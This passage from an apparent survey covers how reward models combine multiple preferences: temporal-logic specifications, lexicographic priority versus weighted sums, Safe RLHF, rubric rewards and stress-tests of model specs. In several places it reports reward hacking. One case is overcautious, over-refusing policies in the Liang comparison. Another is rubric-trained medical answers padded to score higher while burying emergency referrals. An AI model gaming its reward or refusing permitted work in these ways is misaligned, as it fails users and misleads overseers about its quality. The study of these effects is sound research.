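| Reach A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The random action is best for "A or B" but not for either task alone. An agent that takes the maximum of the two extended value functions will never choose it, because each function penalizes the chance of ending at the other goal. With n goals, a similar construction gives a different best action for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of wanted goals. The failure comes from combining the learned values. The rewards themselves still combine exactly, since the reward for "A or B" at any goal is the higher of the two single rewards.

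How much this matters in practice depends on the environment. When Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made the agent sometimes slip in a random direction, both methods stayed near the optimum when slips were rare and fell below it as slips became more common. In the 16-goal grid, the original method fell further, possibly because it passes the errors in its learned values through more operations. In the video game, the two methods did about equally well.

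### Whether a policy can follow a new formula

An agent may fail to earn a reward even when the reward is correct. In an example from the 2021 paper by Jothimurugan and colleagues, a robot has to reach one of two rooms and then a third, but only one of the first two has a path to the third. A robot that goes to the wrong room first gets stuck. Their method, DIRL, trains a separate policy for each step of the task and searches for the sequence of steps most likely to succeed. Its advantage over the original SPECTRL method grew as the specifications became more complex.

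An agent can also satisfy a formula but complete the task badly, because the formula does not rank one success above another. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) describes a robot that must visit a red ball and then a blue one behind a locked door. If the robot learned to reach each ball separately, it walks to the red ball first and then has to go back for the key. In the paper's second example, the agent can complete the task through an area worth 1 point or one worth 10, and agents trained by earlier methods often choose the 1-point area because it is easier to reach.

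Guo and colleagues measured how well policies follow LTL formulas they were not trained on. Their method, GenZ-LTL, trains a policy on randomly chosen subgoals, each with something to reach and possibly things to avoid. Training treats avoidance as a hard constraint instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. Given a new formula, a program builds its Büchi automaton and identifies the subgoals that would make progress. The policy then pursues one subgoal at a time.

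The experiments used 16 formulas, eight in a grid of letters and eight in a simulated space with colored zones. Half came from earlier work, and the other half were longer and had more things to avoid. One of the harder formulas requires the robot to reach blue, then green without touching yellow, then yellow, then blue again without touching magenta or green. The table gives average success rates over five training runs, with 100 attempts per formula in each run.

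| Method | Letters, earlier formulas | Letters, harder | Zones, earlier formulas | Zones, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| RAD-embeddings | 90% | 82% | 94% | 70% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| GCRL-LTL | 87% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| LTL2Action | 62% | 24% | 57% | 12% |

The automaton determined exactly whether each attempt succeeded, so differences in the table come from the policies. Many attempts failed without breaking the rules. On the harder letter formulas, DeepLTL ran out of time in about 23% of attempts and broke the rules in 1%.

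The methods also differ in what is new to them. DeepLTL trains on sequences of subgoals up to a certain length. According to Guo and colleagues, it had probably encountered the sequences behind the earlier zone formulas in training, even though the formulas were new. Its success rate fell when the sequences were longer than those in training. GenZ-LTL avoids this problem because its policy receives only the current subgoal, so a longer formula just adds more subgoals of the same kind. New combinations within a single subgoal are rare because training samples from all of them.

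When an agent works on one subgoal at a time, an early choice can make a later subgoal impossible. GenZ-LTL can also waste time on a subgoal that no state satisfies, such as being in the blue and green zones at once when they don't overlap. It drops that subgoal after a time limit and tries an alternative if the formula allows one, whereas the other methods got stuck.

### Learning a specification from comparisons

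All of these methods require someone to write the formula. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, tried to recover it from a person's choices. In their example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids, and its owner ranks the possible outcomes as follows:

- The best outcome is tulips first, followed by at least one other type.
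- Two outcomes come next: two types starting with daisies or orchids, and tulips alone.
- The worst outcome is no flowers, or only daisies or only orchids.

The owner considers the two middle outcomes incomparable, which is different from liking them equally. A Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this because it gives every outcome a score, and any two scores can be compared. The value of pollinating orchids also depends on what happened earlier, so this preference contains an interaction over time.

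Rahmani and Fu represent such preferences with an automaton that assigns each sequence a rank, and a partial order over the ranks. The learner receives pairs of sequences, each labeled to show whether one is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. It starts with a tree that has a separate state for every observed beginning of a sequence, then merges states when doing so is consistent with the comparisons. For example, it can merge "daisies" with "daisies, daisies" because repeating a flower changes nothing, but it cannot merge "tulips" with "daisies" if the comparisons show that adding orchids leads to a better outcome after tulips than after daisies.

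Deciding whether any automaton with at most k states fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But Rahmani and Fu prove that their algorithm recovers the smallest correct automaton in polynomial time if the data contain certain informative comparisons. For every two states that the automaton must keep separate, these must include a pair of sequences that reveals the difference.

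They tested this on random sequences, with ten datasets of each size and labels computed from the true automaton:

| Sequences in the dataset | Correct automata, each sequence compared with a third of the others | Correct automata, each compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 200 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 400 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 700 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

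Once the automaton is correct, it ranks every sequence correctly, including unseen sequences of any length. This is stronger generalization than any reward model in the earlier sections achieved. But learning a preference about three flowers took about 10,000 comparisons (each of 200 sequences against half of the others). The labels also contained no mistakes, which the proof requires. People's choices are noisy, and while the Bradley-Terry model allows for this, here a single wrong label could prevent two states from merging when they should.

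### Errors in the basic predicates

Compilers for these languages require a way to check whether each atomic predicate is true. Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) state this assumption and call it common in research on learning from specifications. Guo and colleagues likewise assume a known function that labels every state. The assumption is reasonable when a program can compute the predicate, such as whether a robot is in the blue zone. A learned reward model or judge model would have to decide whether an answer is polite, since no program can compute that, and none of these experiments used such a model.

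Combining scores with minimums and maximums doesn't increase the largest error. If every predicate's score is within 0.1 of its true value, the formula's score is too, however long the formula is, whereas the errors in a sum of six scores could add up to 0.6. But learned judges sometimes make large errors, and a single one can change a minimum or maximum.

Temporal operators give a judge many chances to make such an error. Suppose it wrongly labels a polite turn impolite 2% of the time, and its errors are independent. A conversation with 20 polite turns then fails "ensuring polite" 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). "Achieve" can instead pass conversations that should fail. If the judge wrongly detects a clarifying question in 2% of turns that contain none, a 20-turn conversation without any clarifying question has a 33% chance of passing.

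A learned score also has no natural zero like the one that makes SPECTRL's minimum meaningful, so the developer has to choose a threshold, such as the reference score in the log-sigmoid formula. If the threshold is too low, a rude answer gets a positive score and the compiler treats it as polite in every formula that uses the predicate.

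## Conflicts and priorities between preferences

Sometimes no response can satisfy every preference, as when a user asks the library's assistant which painkiller to take. A reward model still has to score one response above another or score them equally, so the developer needs a rule for which preference takes priority.

In a weighted sum, either preference can outweigh the other. The priority rule from the library example, formally called lexicographic priority, instead compares responses on one preference at a time, in a fixed order. The response that scores higher on the first preference where their scores differ ranks higher. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by the first letter that differs.

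### When a weighted sum can imitate a priority

Suppose the first score moves in steps of at least d, and the second score has range R, its highest value minus its lowest. With weights w₁ and w₂, a lead of one step on the first preference adds at least w₁d to the sum. The second preference can take back at most w₂R. The first preference therefore always decides if

w₁/w₂ > R/d

If the library scores both medical advice and brevity in whole numbers from 0 to 10, then d is 1, R is 10, and a ratio of 11 is enough. With three preferences, the weights are 121, 11 and 1, like the place values of a base-11 number. With six, the top weight is 161,051.

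Such weights cause problems in training. With the penalty strength β at 1, one extra point on medical advice would make a response about 60,000 times as likely relative to others. Dividing the whole reward by 11 reduces that factor to 2.7, but one point of brevity then changes the odds by only 10%. Mistakes also matter more, because a one-point error on medical advice outweighs everything brevity can contribute.

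With continuous scores, no finite ratio of weights can give one preference strict priority over another. Even if medical advice has 1,000 times the weight of brevity, a response that leads by 0.005 on medical advice gains only 5 points for it and can lose 10 on brevity. No other formula that combines the two scores into a single number works either. Each medical advice score would need its own range of combined scores, running from the worst brevity score to the best, and these ranges could not overlap. Each range would contain a different fraction, but a continuous score has more possible values than there are fractions.

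### The same winner or the same ranking

A developer who only wants the best response needs much less. Take the three responses from the library example, with medical advice first and brevity second, and give medical advice a weight of 1.1 or 1.5 relative to brevity:

| Response | Avoids medical advice | Brief | Sum with weight 1.1 | Sum with weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
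| B | 6 | 5 | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 13.0 | 17.0 |

The priority rule ranks the responses C, B, A. Weights of 1.1 and 1.5 both put C first, but only 1.5 gets the whole order right. For best-of-n selection, 1.1 is enough as long as C is among the candidates. If the language model never produces C, selection with a weight of 1.1 picks A, the response with the most medical advice, over B.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, make the same distinction for agents that act over many steps. Any deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state is optimal under some reward. They argue that this is not enough, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

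### What a scalar reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate study agents with several Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Each policy has an expected total for each reward, and an objective is any rule that ranks all policies using those totals. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce an objective's ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does.

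Lexicographic priority fails this test whenever at least two of the rewards are nontrivial and are neither equivalent nor exact opposites. Apart from degenerate cases, three other rules also fail it: maximizing the lowest total, counting how many totals reach a threshold, and maximizing one total while keeping another above a threshold.

Skalse and Abate imagine an agent whose goal is to maximize the lower of two reward totals. At each step, it chooses which reward to increase by one point. The best policy balances the two. But if the rewards have different weights, their weighted sum is highest when the agent always chooses the one with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the sum is the same for every policy.

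The theorem is compatible with the weight-ratio argument, which allows a sum to imitate a priority when scores move in steps, because a policy's average can vary continuously even if every single score is yes or no. Suppose avoiding medical advice has a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, so that any response without advice beats any response with it. A policy that avoids advice in 99.0% of its answers and is always brief has an average reward of 2.98. A policy that avoids advice in 99.1% of its answers and is never brief has an average reward of only 1.98, although a strict priority on the averages would rank it higher.

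When a reward model gives one score to a whole response, the Markovian restriction hardly matters, because the score can depend on everything in the response. The developer can use a minimum, a product or a stepped priority as the score. However, such a score still cannot enforce rules about averages across many responses, such as "first minimize how often the assistant gives medical advice, then make its answers brief". Training on any fixed score maximizes its average, and the example above shows how this can reverse the priority.

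The same is true of risk aversion. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. They prove that a Markovian reward cannot express this preference by applying a concave function to the total reward collected over many steps. A reward model that scores the finished response can apply such a function directly, as the log-sigmoid transformation does.

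### Preferences that discount the future differently

A second limit concerns time. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay, so a factor of 0.9 makes a reward worth 10% less one step later. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) examines the case where two objectives have different factors.

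In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Adding up the two discounted values gives:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan.

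Pitis proves that no aggregation method can meet four conditions for every set of objectives. The combined preference must behave like expected utility, it must be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is, today's preferences about tomorrow must match tomorrow's, and every objective must affect the result. These conditions force the combined preference to discount at the same rate as each objective, so they can all be met when the objectives share one rate but not when their rates differ. Pitis proposes letting the reward depend on the past, which adds one parameter per objective, so that the agent does not receive the reward for play again and again.

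This result could apply to a tutoring assistant that gets a reward on every turn, if the developer discounts the student's enjoyment faster than the student's learning. The result doesn't apply to a reward model that scores each finished response once, because nothing is discounted.

### Training with a separate cost model

Developers can also encode a priority in the training procedure instead of the score. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. The policy then maximizes average reward while keeping average cost below a limit. The usual method trains on

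reward − λ · cost

and adjusts λ along the way. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and when the cost falls below the limit, λ falls again, though never below zero. At any moment the policy is training on a weighted sum, but the developer chooses the limit, and the procedure finds the weight.

This differs from lexicographic priority because additional harmlessness is not rewarded once the policy meets the limit, and because the limit applies to the average cost, so safe responses can offset a dangerous one. If 99 responses each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0.

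Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, compared Safe RLHF with several other methods. One was a simple rule for labeling pairs of responses before training with DPO. If both responses are safe, the more helpful one wins, and otherwise the less harmful one wins. Another, Reward Soup, merges the parameters of two policies that developers trained separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, which amounts to a compromise without any priority. GPT-4o scored the results:

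| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: helpful | Harmless | Mistral-7B: helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 5.9 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Safe-first labels with DPO | 5.6 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Reward Soup | 5.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 8.7 |

The safe-first rule puts harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in every label, but it produced the most harmful policies of the three. This may be because it uses DPO rather than because of the rule itself. Safe RLHF and Reward Soup both use reinforcement learning, and another DPO-based method scored only 5.9 on harmlessness with both models. Even without a constraint, Reward Soup matched or beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness. With Mistral, Safe RLHF also lost much of its helpfulness. Liang and colleagues attribute such overcaution to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits too strong an emphasis on harmlessness.

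### Training on pairs in priority order

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, define priority alignment as making sure that a primary objective, such as harmlessness or honesty, meets a set threshold before optimizing a secondary one, such as helpfulness. Their method needs no human labels:

1. A language model writes several responses to each prompt and scores them on both objectives.
2. It reads all the responses and their scores, then writes an improved response and scores that too.
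3. A filter drops the prompt unless the improved response beats all the others on both objectives. It also drops prompts whose scores vary too much or not at all.
4. A program forms pairs in lexicographic order, so the response with the higher primary score wins, and the secondary score breaks ties.
5. The model trains on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that corrects for length.

The table shows GPT-4o's scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of prompts. SafeRLHF is here the name of a dataset.

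| Version | SafeRLHF: harmless | Helpful | WildGuard: harmless | Helpful | HoneSet: honest | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 | 8.22 | 6.09 | 6.30 | 7.75 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.68 | 5.57 | 9.79 | 3.20 | 6.11 | 7.66 |
| SPA with DPO | 9.96 | 5.80 | 8.35 | 5.93 | 6.36 | 7.81 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 | 8.85 | 6.22 | 7.75 | 7.83 |

SPA improved on the original model in all six columns, but it does not always rank first under its own ordering of preferences. On WildGuard, strictly prioritizing harmlessness would favor supervised fine-tuning, which was more harmless than SPA but about half as helpful. On SafeRLHF, it would favor the DPO version, which scored 0.06 higher than SPA on harmlessness but 1.34 lower on helpfulness. SPA ranks first in these cases only if its harmlessness scores count as good enough, and averages don't show how many responses met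 a threshold.

It is also unclear how much the model learned about priority from the training. The improved response beats the others on both objectives, so the objectives don't conflict in pairs that include it. They can conflict in pairs of ordinary responses, but the training loss weights each pair by the difference between the two responses' total scores. Suppose one response scores 9 on harmlessness and 5 on helpfulness, and another scores 8 and 6. The first ranks higher under the priority rule, but both totals are 14, so the pair gets a weight of zero.

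Huang and colleagues also tested the model on new prompts from a dataset it was not trained on. The pair of objectives stayed the same, so this does not test whether a model that has learned to put harmlessness before helpfulness could also put honesty before brevity.

In *ProSocialAlign*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) likewise describe safety as a lexicographic constraint, with a first step that removes harmful continuations and a second that improves empathy, truthfulness and other qualities. They argue that a weighted sum can't do this, partly because it misses some of the best compromises, as it did with response B in the library example. Their first step subtracts from the model's parameters the changes that come from training on harmful answers. This should make harmful text less likely, but neither this step nor the reward model that guides the second sets its probability to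 zero, so the first step is softer than their description suggests.

### Priorities in temporal logic

Formal languages can express a priority exactly. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) adds two operators to linear temporal logic. Ordered disjunction lists options in order of preference, meaning "the first if possible, otherwise the second". Prioritized conjunction joins two such lists and makes the first list more important.

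The library could write two lists for its assistant:

- Never give medical advice, or else refer the user to a doctor after giving it.
- Cite two sources, or else cite one.

Each list can be satisfied in two ways, so the prioritized conjunction has four. If a conversation satisfies the i-th option of the first list and the j-th option of the second, its degree is

k = n₂ · (i − 1) + j

where n₂ is the number of options in the second list. Dividing k by the total number of options plus one gives a dissatisfaction score:

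| Medical advice | Sources | Degree | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two | 1 | 0.2 |
| None | One | 2 | 0.4 |
| Given, with referral | Two | 3 | 0.6 |
| Given, with referral | One | 4 | 0.8 |
| Any other conversation | | | 1 |

The weight-ratio argument applies here too. The second list can change the degree by at most 1, and each step on the first list changes it by 2, so the first list always takes priority. A compiler turns the formula into an automaton whose weights add up to the degree, and the planner searches for the policy with the lowest expected dissatisfaction.

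The planner averages scores across conversations, so the priority holds for single conversations but not for policies. A policy that avoids advice in 60% of conversations and always cites one source has an expected score of 0.56. A policy that avoids advice in 50% and always cites two sources has a lower expected score, 0.40, so the planner chooses the second policy.

In the last row of the table, a conversation without medical advice or sources gets the same score as one that fails everything, because prioritized conjunction requires at least one option in each list to be satisfied. A user who wants a pure priority has to end each list with an option that is always true.

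Li and colleagues leave out negation of these preferences because its meaning is unclear. Negating "a flight, or else a train" could mean preferring the train, being indifferent between the two, or finding them incomparable.

### Priorities in published specifications

AI developers also publish priorities in ordinary language. Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. The 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, so no amount of task success can compensate for a violation.

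OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, handles conflicts mainly by ranking who gives the instructions. The October 2026 version names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, but a chain of command sets the rules for conflicts. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. In IF-RewardBench, most judge models reversed part of this order by favoring the user over the system prompt.

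A chain of command determines whose instruction takes priority, but not how to weigh honesty against care when nobody has given an instruction about it. For those cases, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment that stays faithful to human intent and oversight.

Examples could teach that judgment if they are hard enough. If every plausible rule gives the same answer to an example, neither a language model nor a reward model can learn from it which rule to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and fail to explain what to do in difficult cases. The priority test in *RewardAnything* had the same weakness, since the tie-breaker never mattered.

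### Stress-testing a specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts that a specification does not resolve. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, along with versions in which the user leans toward one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%.

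Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it) and placed each response on it. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement. In a subset of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most models.

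They then checked five OpenAI models against the 2025 version of the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the whole document and voted on each response, which failed if a majority found it noncompliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios from each group | All five models pass | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
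| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the Spec. If five models give very different answers and none is acceptable, the Spec may contain incompatible requirements. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found direct contradictions between principles. But the five models could also share a weakness from training, and even where they disagreed most, at least one gave a passing answer in about 90% of scenarios.

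The opposite problem, in which very different answers all comply with the Spec, may matter more for reward models. This happened in some scenarios, and a reward based on compliance would give those answers the same score. The models filled such gaps with their own preferences. Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, Gemini models tended to favor emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favor efficiency.

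Any two judges agreed on only about 70% of responses, and they often interpreted the same principle differently. If a single judge's objection had been enough to fail a response, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of the most divided scenarios instead of 9.7%. The study used 2025 models and did not cover the October 2026 Spec. Newer judges might agree more often, but they would still need the text to specify which principle comes first.

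### Fixed orderings and case-by-case weighing

The main argument for a fixed ordering is that people can predict and check the result. A developer doesn't have to decide how much one preference counts against another, only how to rank responses on each one and recognize ties. A user also can't get the model to override the first preference by offering more benefits on the others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds an argument about legitimacy. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. OpenAI therefore prefers a chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case.

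The main argument against a fixed ordering is that it lets trivial gains on the first preference override everything else. If a developer scored human control on a fine scale and always put it first, the best agent might be one that asks for permission before every keystroke. The SPA results include a lead of 0.06 on harmlessness against a deficit of 1.34 on helpfulness. When the first score comes from a learned model, a gap as small as 0.06 may be only noise, in which case a fixed ordering would pick the winner at random.

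Weighing each case avoids such results, but it requires judges, who can disagree. The judges in the stress test disagreed about three in ten responses, even with a long written specification.

An obvious compromise is to ignore small differences on the first preference, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose the library treats scores on medical advice as tied if they are within 0.5 of each other, and then looks at brevity:

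| Response | Avoids medical advice | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| D | 6.0 | 1 |
| E | 5.6 | 2 |
| F | 5.2 | 3 |

E beats D and F beats E, both on brevity. But D beats F, because their difference of 0.8 is too large to ignore. No reward model can reproduce these preferences, because scoring E above D and F above E also puts F above D.

Sorting the first score into fixed bands solves the problem. The bands can be set by pass marks or by a few levels such as "no advice", "general information" and "a specific dose". Each response belongs to exactly one band, and the second preference decides the order within it. The bands also restore the minimum step d, so a moderate weight ratio can reproduce the whole ranking. Some rubrics gate essential criteria in this way, as the next section describes. Two nearly identical responses can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so the boundaries should mark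 differences that people care about, such as the difference between explaining what ibuprofen is and telling a user how much to take.

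## Rubric rewards: how combined criteria behave under training

A rubric lists the criteria that a good response to a prompt should meet, usually with a weight for each. In rubric-based training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, a judge model checks each response against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts on each response into one reward. Developers use this method for tasks such as medical advice and creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Language models often write the rubrics, because each prompt needs its own.

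The standard formula is a weighted sum. If sᵢ is 1 when the response meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, then

R = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

A criterion that describes something to avoid gets a negative weight and drops out of the denominator.

### How a weighted sum can reward the worse response

Suppose a user reports chest pain and a numb arm. The rubric gives a weight of 3 to one essential criterion, telling the user to call an ambulance, and a weight of 1 to each of four extras: explaining possible causes, listing other warning signs, suggesting questions for a doctor and giving advice on diet. Response P covers all four extras but never mentions an ambulance, so it scores 4/7, or 0.57. Response Q only tells the user to call an ambulance, so it scores 3/7, or 0.43, and the weighted sum ranks it below P.

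Training then makes responses like P more common. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the difference of 1/7 multiplies P's probability relative to Q's by about four.

A weight above 4 on the essential criterion would put Q first, but in a rubric with 30 criteria, the essential one would need a weight above 29 to outweigh all the others combined.

A response that meets all five criteria still scores highest, so a perfect optimizer would find it, but real training improves whatever is easiest to improve. Adding a paragraph about diet is easier than recognizing an emergency because it takes almost no clinical reasoning. Suppose the same amount of training could either raise the share of responses that mention an ambulance from 10% to 20%, or raise the share that cover each extra from 50% to 100%. The first would add 0.04 to the average reward, and the second would add 0.29.

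### Changing only the aggregation rule

In September 2026, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether this happens in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO, using rubrics of about 20 to 30 criteria and eight responses per prompt. They measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and resembles the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

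Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," a trained policy replied with 10,900 characters. Physicians had written two criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in a long text, and the reply failed both.

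The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the starting model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9. Adding a needless, risky test changed the reward by 0.3 points because no criterion prohibited it. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the added test were too small to distinguish from noise.

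The researchers then sorted the same criteria, word for word, into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it:

R = Σₖ Wₖ · (Πᵢ qᵢ) / Σₖ Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k, and qᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i of that group. Meeting a criterion now adds little to the expected reward unless the response is likely to meet the rest of its group. If a group has three criteria and the policy meets each of the other two half the time, independently, then meeting the third adds a quarter of the group's weight on average. In the editing test, naming an item no longer raised the reward, which changed by −0.3 points.

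The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause. If a response triggers the clause, for example by delaying urgent care, it gets no credit for that group, whatever else it contains.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
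| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of those points, so length was not the main cause. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help either, which fits the arithmetic above, because a weight of 3 is small in a rubric with dozens of criteria. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to keep the policy close to the starting model.

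These results are strong evidence against scoring criteria one by one and adding up the scores, at least in medicine. They are weaker evidence for requiring every criterion to be met, because partial credit within each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one score also worked about as well, even though this lets the judge give credit when some criteria are unmet.

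No version of the reward brought appropriateness back to the starting model's level. ProRubric still adds up the groups' scores, so extra material can still raise the reward, and its policy wrote answers of about 9,800 characters. Two judges that compared answers without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric's were better than the starting model's. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in 67% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model's in 80%.

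The damage also depends on the subject. On a second measure of appropriateness, which used the same four criteria in every subject, the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Grouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science rubrics require things like a specific derivation, and a policy can't meet that requirement just by naming the derivation.

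In all these runs, the researchers supplied the combining rule, either as a formula or as an instruction to the judge. The results show how each rule affects a policy, but not whether a reward model could learn the right rule from single preferences.

### Gates on essential criteria

A gate gives a response credit for the extras only if it meets the essential criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion "essential" or "additional", score it from 0 to 1, and multiply the weighted sum by a mask m:

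R = m · Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ

The mask is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. In the chest pain example, P now scores 0 and Q still scores 3/7. The extras still matter among responses that pass, so a response that meets the ambulance criterion and all four extras scores higher than Q.

They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, on three datasets and compared their method with a reward that only checks the final answer. The average score across 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher with their method. However, the method also adds criteria for intermediate steps, a specially trained judge and a rescaling of scores, so the main comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the gate.

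The rescaling can interfere with the gate. Yu and colleagues stretch the scores on each criterion within a group of responses so that small differences count for more. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three responses score 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 on an essential criterion. Stretching changes these scores to 0, 0.33 and 1, so the middle response fails the gate even though its original score was above the threshold. Whether a response counts as meeting an essential criterion therefore depends partly on the other responses in its group.

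*GDPO* provides cleaner evidence from training DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to earn, and the policy maximized it first, which reduced accuracy. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

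They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO training and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. The share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO. With the length reward conditional on correctness, training prioritized correctness over length, which moderate changes in the rewards' weights had not achieved. The correctness check was also unusually reliable, since a program can compare a final answer with the known solution.

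Some rubrics use vetoes instead. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes "pitfall" criteria for common errors in describing images. One confirmed violation cancels the credit for the final answer and all the positive criteria.

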